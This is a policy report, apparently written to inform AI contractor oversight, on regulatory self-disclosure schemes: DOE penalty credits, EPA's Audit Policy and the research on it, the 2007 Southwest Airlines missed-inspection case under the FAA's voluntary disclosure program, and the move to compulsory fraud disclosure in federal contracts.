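The enforcement figures show no decline so far. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments said it too had lost many staff in fiscal 2025, but it issued 18 enforcement outcomes, compared with 15 the year before. It attributed the rise to more significant safety and security events. These figures are a poor measure of the cuts' effect, because cases take so long. DOE's July 2025 notices about the toluene spill at Paducah, for example, concerned an event in March 2023. Most of the 2025 cases also began with an event, whereas any fall in detection would mostly affect violations that cause none.

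The Central Plateau Cleanup Company identified 30 percent fewer issues of all kinds in fiscal 2025 (1,908) than in fiscal 2024 (2,734). The figures alone can't show whether the company had fewer problems or recorded fewer of them.

DOE was also revising its nuclear safety requirements during this period, in response to a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In a report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) said that it had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its response plan before fiscal 2025 and had since told the board that three other items would be late. Revising requirements can change the number of reports even if contractors behave as before, because they stop reporting breaches of requirements that DOE drops and may report more when it adds new ones.

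Another change could affect detection more directly, by reducing the number of reviews done before nuclear facilities restart. In these reviews, which some facilities also need before first starting work, the contractor and DOE check whether the facility is ready. Fewer of them would give DOE fewer chances to find violations that contractors had missed or kept quiet about. In a 1999 review of this kind at Y-12, DOE found workers doing several activities without approved procedures or in violation of them. In 2023 the board questioned a draft order that would have let facilities shut for up to 18 months restart without such a review. DOE worked with the board on its concerns and issued the final order in September 2024.

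Without NTS counts for 2025 and 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether the staffing cuts or the rule changes have affected reporting.

### Whether the credit has made DOE's sites safer

None of these audits and annual reports isolates the effect of the credit on safety, or even on the number of self-reports. GAO's favorable view in 1999 was about how DOE ran the program. DOE has called its penalties a valuable tool, but it has not published a comparison separating the effect of the credit from that of the fines.

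Such a comparison would be difficult. DOE introduced the credit together with the penalties, so there was never a period when contractors faced fines without the credit. DOE also offered it to every contractor that could be fined, so the exempt laboratories are the closest available comparison group. The rules have also changed, most clearly in 2001.

The evidence that the program saves DOE money is better. DOE said in 2023 that its enforcement office uses the NTS "in lieu of an onsite inspection program," and that without voluntary reports it would probably have to inspect all its sites periodically. It estimated that running the NTS costs the government about $200,000 a year, or roughly $950 per report. Its staff spend about four hours reviewing each report.

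Other parts of DOE do inspect the sites. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, for example, issued 25 reports on safety and emergency management in fiscal 2025. But if contractors come to expect less scrutiny and report fewer violations, DOE could mistake the decline for an improvement in safety.

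## Environmental self-audits: the best-measured scheme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the Audit Policy, a scheme similar to DOE's, since January 1996. It covers far more companies than DOE's scheme and is easier for outsiders to study. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, enough for researchers to compare them statistically with facilities that disclosed nothing.

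EPA introduced the policy during a dispute with the states. After cases like Coors's, several states passed laws that kept companies' audit documents out of court, gave companies immunity for violations they reported, or did both. EPA thought these laws went too far and offered companies smaller penalties instead.

### What EPA waives and what it keeps

An EPA civil penalty has two parts. The gravity-based part punishes the violation. The economic benefit part takes back what the company gained by not complying, for example by delaying the purchase of pollution control equipment.

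Under its current policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), EPA waives the entire gravity-based part of the penalty for a company that meets nine conditions. It waives 75 percent if the company meets all but the first, which requires finding the violation through an audit or a compliance management system. A company that finds a violation by chance can therefore get a larger reduction than the 50 percent DOE allows for finding and reporting one.

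EPA can collect the economic benefit of a violation even from a company that meets every condition, though it may waive an insignificant amount. EPA says that a company has an incentive to comply on time if it risks losing what it gained by delay, just as a taxpayer who pays late expects to owe interest. It also says that recovering the gain protects companies that obeyed the law from competitors that saved money by breaking it.

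Suppose a company saved $300,000 by running a plant without a required filter, and the gravity-based part of its penalty would be $200,000. If EPA catches the violation, the company pays $500,000. If the company discloses it and meets all nine conditions, it pays $300,000. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, it pays $350,000.

EPA also generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses in good faith, although the Justice Department makes the final decision and individual employees can still face charges. Since 1986, EPA has refrained from routinely requesting audit reports to start investigations. This reduces the risk that an audit will expose the company, but EPA can still ask for the information if it has independent evidence of a violation.

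### The nine conditions

EPA gives the full waiver if:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required.
3. It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, or sooner if the law sets a shorter deadline.
4. It did so before EPA or another regulator would probably have learned of the violation.
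5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent the violation from happening again.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an order or consent agreement.
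9. The company cooperated with EPA.

The 21 days start when anyone working for the facility or acting on its behalf has objectively reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A company therefore has less room than a DOE contractor to delay by screening its findings slowly.

EPA is also stricter about harm. DOE can halve a fine after a serious accident if the corrective action was good, while EPA gives no credit under the Audit Policy for a violation that caused serious harm. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA denied credit because of serious harm or danger fewer than 12 times. Either EPA interprets this exclusion narrowly, or companies with such violations rarely use the policy.

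### How much companies use it now

EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. It also carried out more than 14,000 inspections, record reviews and other monitoring activities that year. The number of disclosures seems to have changed little in recent years. A law firm's summary, Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), reported about 545 a year through EPA's online system, although this is a slightly different count.

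EPA created that system in 2015 because, in the words of its notice, the volume of disclosures had "taxed the Agency's ability to promptly resolve" them. Companies now have to use it for all civil disclosures except those from new owners, and EPA processes the submissions automatically. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* reported that EPA planned only to spot-check them. The law firm also said that EPA, unlike DOE, expected to release disclosures on request, even before resolving the case.

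The Trump administration wants companies to use the policy more. In *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then EPA's acting head of enforcement, told enforcement staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits. Pritzlaff also told them to look for the quickest and cheapest route to compliance, and to get headquarters' approval before negotiating for remedies such as third-party audits.

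Geis and Patel (2026) report in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy* that former EPA and Justice Department officials think this approach weakens deterrence. EPA (2026) said it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years, but Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* that former officials credited the previous administration. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that EPA had concluded historically few cases in court and that penalties in its administrative cases were much lighter. If companies come to expect fewer or smaller penalties, a waiver will be worth less to them.

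### Whether companies disclose anything serious

EPA reported in its 1999 evaluation of the policy that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In its survey of users, 88 percent said they would use the policy again, but EPA surveyed only companies that had already chosen to disclose. Neither figure shows what they disclosed.

Pfaff and colleagues obtained EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999. They compared the about 3,400 violations in those files with more than 20,000 from EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years.

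| | Audit Policy | EPA administrative cases | EPA court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to report, notify or keep records | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Violations of the emergency planning law | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Average fine per violation, before any credit | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The emergency planning law requires companies to tell local authorities which hazardous substances they keep. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. In 511 cases it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and in the other 89 it had no spill plan for diesel fuel.

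The result held when Pfaff and colleagues counted only the first violation in each case, which kept a few very large cases like GTE's from distorting the percentages. Three of these large cases accounted for 1,493 of the violations. The disclosed violations were also less serious than others under the same law, judging by the fines. For hazardous waste, the average fine was $468 under the Audit Policy and $20,537 in administrative cases. Two sections of the emergency planning law were exceptions, with higher fines for the disclosed violations.

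This comparison has a selection problem because companies chose which violations to disclose and EPA chose where to send its inspectors. If EPA concentrates on illegal emissions, its cases will look more serious than the average violation, whatever companies disclose. Some companies may also find serious violations in their audits, fix them and tell no one. The study is therefore good evidence that companies disclosed mostly paperwork violations, but it doesn't show that their audits found nothing worse.

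Pfaff and colleagues think the structure of the penalty may explain the pattern. If EPA waives the gravity-based part and keeps the rest, a company that considers only the fine will disclose when

gravity-based share of the penalty > 1 − detection probability

This is the reporting condition from Kaplow and Shavell's model, applied to EPA's penalties. It depends on the share of the penalty that EPA waives, not on the total. In the example of the missing filter, the gravity-based part is 40 percent of the penalty, so the company gains by disclosing only if EPA is more than 60 percent likely to catch it. EPA waived GTE's gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million, which was 98 percent of the total. The rest was the $52,264 GTE had saved by not reporting its batteries, so GTE gained by disclosing if its chance of being caught was more than about 2 percent.

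Companies usually save little by neglecting paperwork and much more by not installing equipment, so EPA's waiver is worth most for the least serious violations. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this properly because they knew how much of the penalty was for economic benefit in only eight cases. In six of those, including GTE's, it was about 2 percent of the total or less.

Other explanations are possible too. Missing paperwork may be easier to find than a leak. A company that admits to illegal emissions may face a lawsuit from its neighbors, which EPA cannot waive, while one that corrects and discloses a reporting failure generally will not. EPA's second condition probably contributes as well, since it excludes from credit any violation found through emissions measurements that a plant's permit already requires.

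Pfaff and colleagues also warned that minor disclosures might take up staff time that EPA could have spent on serious cases. EPA's explanation for moving disclosures online in 2015 suggests they were right to worry.

### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Toffel (2008) built a data set on the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or targeted them through a "compliance incentive program." In many of these programs, EPA warns companies that it is more likely to inspect them if they don't audit themselves and disclose what they find. It told small steel mills, for instance, that they could come forward "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections."

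Toffel and Short describe an earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel with a similar result. It compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Those that disclosed violations were more likely to operate in industries and regions with many inspections.

However, one study found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. Researchers compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught in the same period. This comparison may have hidden an effect. Regulators catch many violators by inspecting them, so the companies that did not disclose had probably been inspected often too.

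Selection could bias Short and Toffel's study in the other direction. Regulators tend to inspect facilities they expect to have problems, and a facility with many problems has more to disclose, so an inspection might predict disclosure without causing it. The compliance incentive programs are more persuasive evidence if EPA writes to a whole industry, because it is then not singling out facilities with bad records. But EPA may still pick industries where it expects many violations.

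The threat of inspection may also matter after a company has disclosed a violation. The Stanford Social Innovation Review, covering later work by Short and Toffel, reported that close observation by regulators did more than threats of punishment to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

### Whether disclosers behave better afterwards

In a 2007 study of facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected a facility less after it disclosed a violation, especially if it already had a good record. Facilities that disclosed also had better compliance records afterwards. EPA does not promise fewer inspections and officially holds that audits do not replace them, but it has acknowledged that it may give lower inspection priority to facilities known to audit themselves.

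*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), the published version, reached similar conclusions. Regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself effectively, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Because these companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, Toffel and Short thought the lighter treatment was justified.

The two findings complicate each other because inspectors who visit a facility less often will find fewer violations there even if nothing has improved. Inspectors may also be more lenient toward a company that has cooperated. The 2008 version of the study partly avoids these problems by measuring abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which can happen whether or not an inspector is present. These events became less common at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but Toffel and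 Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean past records and none at those with a history of problems.

Selection is a serious problem here. A company that discloses a violation may have just hired a better environmental manager or started an audit program, and its performance might have improved without any disclosure. A regulator can still use disclosure to decide where to send inspectors, because it can identify a well-run facility even if disclosing did not improve how the facility is run. But the regulator can't assume that a larger credit would make companies safer, because if disclosure is only a sign of good management, persuading badly managed companies to disclose may not improve them.

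Guerrero and Innes's comparison of state laws avoids part of this difficulty, because a state's law applies both to companies that disclose and to those that don't. Their finding that limited immunity was followed by less pollution is therefore better evidence about the effect of an incentive. But states chose whether to adopt such laws, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution.

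Researchers can avoid the problem in a laboratory by setting the penalties themselves. Landeo and Spier, in *Ordered Leniency*, tested a rule that gives members of a group a lower penalty if they report their joint offense early, and found that members raced to report. The rule could have the same effect on a contractor and a subcontractor that both know about a violation, but not on a single company that is sure nobody else knows.

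### What could carry over to a few large contractors

There is little evidence that a credit increases the number of reports. EPA offered its waiver to the whole country at once, so there was no group of companies without it to compare against. Disclosures rose in each of the policy's first four years, but that could have happened simply because more companies heard about it. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than half of the respondents said they would expand their audits in exchange for lower penalties, but this shows only what they intended to do.

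The evidence about which violations companies disclose is better, and it probably applies to contractors too. Companies mostly disclosed violations for which EPA's waiver removed nearly the whole penalty. EPA keeps the part of the penalty that recovers the company's economic benefit from the violation. A lost fee has much the same effect on a DOE contractor, because reporting a violation does not necessarily reduce the fee lost. A credit that covers only the fine may therefore mostly bring in reports of violations that would not have cost the contractor any fee.

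EPA's reasons for recovering the economic benefit apply more strongly to contractors paid a fixed price than to those whose costs the government reimburses. A fixed-price contractor keeps whatever it saves by skipping maintenance or training, so a full pardon for reported violations would let it profit from breaking the rules. A contractor whose costs are reimbursed gains little by skipping them.

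The evidence better supports the idea that the threat of inspection leads to disclosure, despite the one contrary comparison. But many of the companies EPA regulates can go a long time without seeing an inspector, so a visit may sharply raise their estimate of the chance of detection. DOE has staff at its sites all year, so another visit would probably change a contractor's estimate much less. A more specific warning might work better. For example, DOE could announce that it will check radiation work permits at every site the following year, and invite contractors to report problems before the checks begin.

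The saving in inspections would carry over least. EPA can inspect facilities that disclose violations less often and send the inspectors to thousands of other facilities. A regulator with a few contractors has nowhere else to send most of its inspectors, and it could not safely stop inspecting a plutonium facility just because the contractor had reported a violation. It also knows its contractors well, so it learns less from a self-report about how well they are run.

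EPA's exclusion of repeat violations would also cause problems. A contractor that does similar work in dozens of buildings on one site could easily have two related violations within three years, and it would get no credit for reporting the second.

The link between disclosure and better conduct is the hardest finding to apply to AI contracts. Toffel and Short's results are averages across many facilities, and the two researchers found no improvement at facilities with poor records. EPA can reward the well-run facilities and concentrate on the rest. A government with only a few contractors may be unable to quickly replace one with a poor record, and the Audit Policy studies give little reason to expect that self-reporting alone would improve that contractor's safety.

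## Southwest Airlines and the misuse of voluntary disclosure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, relied much more on individual judgment than EPA's automated system does. When an airline disclosed a maintenance violation in 2007, it reported to the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance. That inspector alone could accept the report, waive the fine and close the case. That March, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on dozens of aircraft, and the inspector let it keep flying them.

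### A full waiver in exchange for stopping at once

FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006), which set out the rules then in force, ordinarily gave an airline 24 hours after discovering a violation to tell FAA, and 10 working days to send a written report. If FAA accepted the disclosure, it sent the airline a letter of correction and imposed no fine. The letter included a schedule for fixing the problem, and FAA could withdraw the letter and reopen the case if the airline did not carry out the fix.

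FAA therefore waived the whole fine, whereas DOE can waive only half for reporting. In return, FAA set five conditions. One was that the airline take immediate action to end the violation, as a DOE contractor seeking credit must also do. To do that, an airline that has missed a mandatory inspection must ground the aircraft until someone inspects it.

Pilots, mechanics and other employees can report their own mistakes through a separate scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews each report, and neither the airline nor FAA uses it to punish the employee. The reports omit identifying details. The program protects the employee, who may be the only person who knows about the mistake, while voluntary disclosure protects the company. An airline often learns of a violation from an employee's report and then discloses it to FAA.

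### The missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000.

Southwest said it discovered on March 14, 2007 that it had missed some of these inspections. The next day it told FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, who supervised other inspectors. According to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at DOT, FAA's parent department, the supervisor encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure but did not order it to ground the aircraft. Southwest made the disclosure on March 19.

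Southwest stated on the disclosure form that the violation had stopped, but it flew some of the aircraft until March 23. In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, Scovel (2008), then the department's inspector general, told Congress that Southwest officials later said the supervisor had given them verbal permission to do so. Several of the aircraft had passed through airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When it finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

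Southwest first thought it might have missed inspections on 100 aircraft, but the final number was 46. According to Defense Daily, the FAA counted 59,791 flights by these aircraft between June 2006 and the discovery of the missed inspections, and another 1,451 afterward. The inspector general estimated that the later flights carried 145,000 passengers.

On March 20, 2007, Southwest disclosed that 70 other aircraft were overdue for a check of their backup rudder system. It again said that the violation had stopped, but estimated the checks would take about 14 days. Both statements could be true only if it grounded many of the aircraft for days. Southwest kept flying them for another 10 days, and the same supervisor accepted the disclosure.

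### How two inspectors exposed it

Bobby Boutris, an inspector in the FAA office that oversaw Southwest, had complained since 2003 about how the airline tracked mandatory inspections. His testimony about what followed is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record, *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

In January 2007 the supervisor assigned Boutris to review Southwest's system for complying with safety orders. Southwest asked for a different inspector, but the office manager kept Boutris on the job. In February Boutris told the airline that the review would include aircraft records. The review was due to start on March 15, the day Southwest first told the FAA about the missed inspections. Boutris concluded that Southwest had checked its records because an inspector was about to check them.

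A week later, at Chicago's Midway airport, Boutris saw a cracked Southwest fuselage under repair, learned that the aircraft had been flying with its inspection overdue, and reported this to the office manager. Someone then filed an anonymous complaint against Boutris, and the FAA took him off oversight of the airline for five months. Nobody ever substantiated the complaint. According to the office manager, the supervisor had said it came from a Southwest representative.

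FAA reviewers concluded in April 2007 that the supervisor had condoned the flights. The supervisor later admitted this, saying, "politically, I felt that grounding the SWA aircraft would have negative consequences." FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. By then Boutris had sent the evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. Boutris and a second FAA inspector, Douglas Peters, also took their concerns to Congress, which held the hearing in April 2008.

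In March 2008 FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million, which CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures* called the largest ever. Southwest settled for $7.5 million a year later. All but $200,000 of the proposed penalty was for flights after the discovery, according to Successful Meetings' *Southwest Airlines Charged with Flying Faulty Planes*. That is about $6,900 per flight, compared with about $3 for each earlier one. FAA therefore penalized the original lapse very lightly and its continuation heavily, which is roughly what a disclosure program should do, but it acted a year late and under pressure from whistleblowers and Congress.

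### Which conditions failed

| FAA's condition | What happened at Southwest |
|---|---|
| The airline tells FAA immediately, before FAA learns of the violation another way | Southwest told FAA within a day, but on the date an inspector was due to start checking |
| The violation is inadvertent | The missed inspections may have been, but after March 14 Southwest knew they were overdue |
| The violation raises no reasonable question about the airline's qualifications | FAA had already accepted multiple disclosures of violated safety orders from Southwest |
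| The airline takes immediate action to end the violation | Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times |
| The airline has a plan to fix the cause and later audits the result | Southwest counseled its staff and planned to add one employee, then missed the same inspections on three more aircraft |

The clearest failure was that Southwest kept flying the aircraft after disclosing the violation. The FAA could easily have checked this by comparing a list of the aircraft with their flights, but its office did not obtain the tail numbers until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure.

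The plan to fix the cause was also weak. In its follow-up audit, Southwest blamed "individual human error" and reported that its solution had worked. FAA accepted this explanation. When MCS gave DOE a similar one for the crane at Portsmouth, DOE refused it credit. The inspector general found that Southwest had violated four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and March 2008. Southwest discovered the last of these only because the inspector general had asked it to recheck its figures.

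The timing of the disclosure is harder to judge. FAA ordinarily gave no credit for a disclosure made in anticipation of an inspection, so if Boutris was right, Southwest should have been ineligible from the start. But EPA uses the threat of inspection to prompt disclosures, and an upcoming FAA inspection seems to have prompted Southwest to report its missed inspections, whether or not it deserved credit for doing so.

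### Why the regulator went along

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA office that oversaw Southwest had shown signs of it before 2007. In 2005 the office manager complained that the supervisor had let the airline disclose a violation that an FAA inspector had already found. A review that December found five cases in which the supervisor had sent Southwest a mild notice when FAA should have started enforcement. According to Scovel, there was no evidence that FAA acted on that finding.

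Southwest had also hired an FAA inspector who had worked under the supervisor. The inspector moved to the airline in two weeks and took charge of its disclosures, its compliance with safety orders and its dealings with FAA. Boutris testified that the supervisor then worked directly with this former subordinate and bypassed the inspector responsible for the aircraft.

The FAA's leadership had encouraged this kind of closeness. Under a Customer Service Initiative announced in 2003, the agency defined its customers as the people and companies that requested its services, which in practice meant airlines and other operators. The inspector general thought this had unintentionally harmed oversight.

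FAA became too close to Southwest even though it buys nothing from the airline, so this problem can arise without DOE's double role as customer and regulator. But DOE has a protection that FAA lacked in 2007. Its enforcement office is separate, so a sympathetic local official cannot grant the credit alone. At FAA, the program required only the supervisor to review the disclosure, so the office manager did not understand how serious the Southwest violation was.

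### What FAA changed

The inspector general made eight recommendations, and FAA agreed to six. From May 2008, FAA required the manager of the local office to approve a disclosure when accepting it and again when closing it. A senior airline official also had to sign. In 2012, Congress required FAA to confirm that neither the airline nor an inspector had previously reported a violation with the same root causes.

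The FAA also agreed to a two-year cooling-off period, which took effect in 2011. An airline can still hire an inspector who used to oversee it, but that person cannot represent the airline to the FAA during those two years.

FAA refused to rotate supervisory inspectors among airlines every few years. It estimated that this would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone and said regular moves would be impractical for families. It also resisted creating an independent body to investigate employees' safety concerns, and offered a new internal reporting system, which the inspector general called unacceptable. An FAA office later investigated such concerns under the 2012 law. According to FAA's *2014 Annual Report* (2021), the office's cases included weak oversight and retaliation against whistleblowers.

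### Whether the changes worked

The inspector general returned to the program in 2014. For the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), auditors interviewed 53 inspectors and sampled 110 of the 1,335 disclosures that ten airlines had made in just under five years. Managers were now approving disclosures, but often without the information they needed:

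- In 42 of the 110 cases, the file did not show that the airline had properly carried out its fix and that the fix was working.
- In 77 cases, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up inspection.
- Three of the ten airlines had not done the required self-audits, and seven of the ten FAA offices did not routinely read the results.

A manager's signature in addition to the inspector's adds little if the manager relies on what the inspector says. Auditors found that managers typically did this when the file was incomplete. One airline disclosed that it had missed a mandatory battery inspection and promised to upgrade its tracking system. The upgrade failed, and the airline missed another inspection. Even after the airline disclosed the second miss, FAA's inspectors did not know that the fix was incomplete.

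FAA was also poor at spotting repeat violations. Inspectors at eight of the ten offices relied on memory to catch them, although staff changed often. One new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that FAA had already accepted nine similar ones from the same airline.

Analysis across airlines had made the least progress. The FAA had started sorting disclosures by type to look for national trends, but its inspectors could not use the results. A working group proposed a better system in 2011, but the FAA postponed it for lack of money. Meanwhile, three local offices had begun using disclosures to plan their own inspections.

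The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Program and Data Limitations* (2015) found similar weaknesses in a smaller program for hazardous cargo. In 31 of 48 closed cases, FAA did not have enough evidence that the airline had completed and audited its fix. FAA had also accepted 11 disclosures of the same kind of violation from one airline.

FAA has since tightened its written rules. Under FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), airlines must identify root causes in their reports, and FAA can warn a repeat offender that it will reject further disclosures of the same problem. If FAA rejects a report for failing the program's conditions, it can use the whole report as evidence against the airline. This should discourage false answers like Southwest's, but it could also deter an airline from reporting if it isn't sure it qualifies.

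Problems also recurred at the FAA office that oversaw Southwest. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Department of Transportation later substantiated whistleblowers' claims that inspectors found dealing with the airline intimidating and that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office from 2018 to 2020. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reports that Southwest rejected a related audit's criticism of its safety culture. The whistleblowers' claims were not specifically about voluntary disclosure, but they suggest that new approval steps had not ended the close relationship between the office and the airline behind the 2007 case.

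### The case for keeping the program

Even at the height of the scandal, Scovel supported self-disclosure and did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines. The 2014 audit called the program an important catalyst for improvements in maintenance, operations and training, and reported that 98 percent of the airlines in its main category had taken part since 2008.

The strongest argument for voluntary disclosure is that airlines can see hazards that inspectors miss. They find most of the violations they disclose through their own audits, maintenance data and employees' reports. One airline disclosed that it had flown an aircraft four times with a main battery past its shelf life. An FAA inspector would have caught this only by checking that battery while it was in use. The airline traced the mistake to a fault in its parts-tracking system and corrected it, and had reported no further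 incidents of that kind by the time of the audit.

The FAA could not have replaced these reports with its own inspections. When Southwest made its disclosure, inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999. An earlier audit of five other large airlines had found that inspectors left 26 percent of their planned inspections incomplete.

Airlines also disclose more than paperwork errors. In the 2014 audit, late inspections and maintenance mistakes were among the most common violations, along with documentation errors. By contrast, companies using EPA's policy disclosed mostly reporting failures, perhaps because EPA, unlike FAA, does not waive the entire penalty. The auditors did not compare the violations airlines disclosed with the violations inspectors found, so it is unclear whether airlines held back their most serious violations.

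Confidential programs for individuals have produced far more reports. The FAA's program for air traffic controllers collected over 41,000 between 2008 and the end of 2011, according to AIN's *Inspector General Says ATSAP Needs Work* (2012). The FAA had only recently begun to analyze them for safety trends.

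## When federal contracts made disclosure compulsory

The Defense Department also began with a voluntary program, opened in 1986, that rewarded contractors for reporting themselves. Contractors used the program less over time. In 2008 the government began requiring companies with larger contracts to disclose fraud and a few related offenses. It also threatened to stop doing business with companies whose managers knowingly failed to disclose them.

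### The voluntary program of 1986

A presidential commission had concluded in 1986 that defense contractors should police themselves and report potential fraud. Under the program, a contractor that came forward could generally conduct its own investigation, which the government then checked. It could also expect to pay less than the triple damages usually owed under the False Claims Act, the law the government uses to sue companies that knowingly bill it falsely. The department would wait until the investigation was over before acting on any suspension, a temporary ban on new contracts.

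By September 1994, 138 contractors had made 325 disclosures, according to GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996). Large companies made most of them, with 48 of the department's top 100 contractors making 222. The other 103 came from 90 companies, out of more than 32,000 that did business with the department.

The Defense Department said it had recovered $290 million through the program, equal to about 17 percent of what the Justice Department reported in defense procurement fraud settlements over roughly the same period. GAO thought the figure was too high because it included $75 million that one contractor had billed too early. The department later paid that amount in full, so the government had lost only the interest. Without that case, the total was about $215 million. The department recovered nothing in 52 of the 129 cases it had closed.

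Disclosures peaked at 58 in fiscal 1988 and fell to 25 in 1994, while whistleblower lawsuits increased. The False Claims Act lets private citizens, often employees, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and Congress had raised their share in 1986. Some contractors said the lawsuits discouraged them from disclosing, because more employees learn about the fraud during an internal investigation, and any of them could sue before the company was ready to disclose. The lawsuits should also have encouraged disclosure by making fraud more likely to come out. GAO found no data to explain the decline.

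The program was also slow, with closed cases having taken an average of 2.8 years. Contractors usually had to pay for their own internal investigations.

To qualify, a contractor had to come forward before it realized the government was about to catch it. The Defense Department, as the customer, accepted some disclosures that prosecutors at the Justice Department thought had come too late. Similarly, FAA's local supervisor was more lenient toward Southwest than other inspectors were.

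### Why the government stopped relying on volunteers

In the mid-1990s the Justice Department called the Defense Department's program for reporting suspected fraud a model for voluntary disclosure. In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for a compulsory rule because few companies had used the program. The two councils that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, agreed. In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), they wrote that contractors had "largely ignored" voluntary disclosure for ten years.

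Many contractors and their representatives objected, arguing that disclosures might have fallen because companies had become more honest or were reporting problems informally to contracting officers. The councils replied that nobody had offered specific evidence of informal reports, and that the government was still prosecuting many violations that companies had not disclosed. One agency's inspector general said contractors had not reported the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated.

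This shows that the government learned of most detected fraud in other ways, but not that companies had known about it and kept quiet. One critic asked the Justice Department to show that senior managers had known of violations and chosen not to disclose them. The councils provided no figures on this. The distinction matters because a company cannot report fraud it doesn't know about, even when disclosure is required.

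The councils also relied on the experience of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites and had already put a compulsory disclosure clause in its contracts. Its inspector general said contractors were reporting more wrongdoing, and earlier. Some contractors disagreed, and one complained that investigators had used the clause to pursue employees who left early while claiming to be at work. Neither side gave figures in the notice, so this is only weak evidence that compulsory disclosure works.

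The councils' first proposal exempted contracts for commercial products and work performed overseas, which caused a public outcry. In June 2008, before the councils had finished the rule, Congress passed the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which required contractors to report crimes and overpayments and removed both exemptions. The new rule took effect that December.

### What a contractor must disclose

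The duty is in a standard contract clause, FAR 52.203-13. A contractor must make a disclosure if it has "credible evidence" that one of its principals, employees, agents or subcontractors has, in connection with the contract:

- committed a federal crime involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities; or
- violated the civil False Claims Act.

The councils first proposed "reasonable grounds to believe" as the standard. Contractors said this was so vague that they would report mere suspicions to protect themselves. The councils changed it to "credible evidence," a higher standard that gives a company time to examine an allegation before disclosing it.

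The contractor must report in writing to the agency's inspector general and send a copy to the contracting officer. The councils wanted investigators to receive these reports because a contracting officer is poorly placed to evaluate criminal conduct. They also thought a legal duty would help executives who favored disclosure argue for it inside the company. Opponents expected employees to report less to their managers if they knew the company had to pass everything on.

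Larger contractors must also have an internal control system to prevent and detect misconduct, which must include full cooperation with government audits and investigations. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products do not need such a system, but they still have to disclose. The exemption is important for software because the government buys much of it as a commercial product.

A contractor must include the same clause in its larger subcontracts. A subcontractor discloses directly to the inspector general, so the main contractor cannot block the report.

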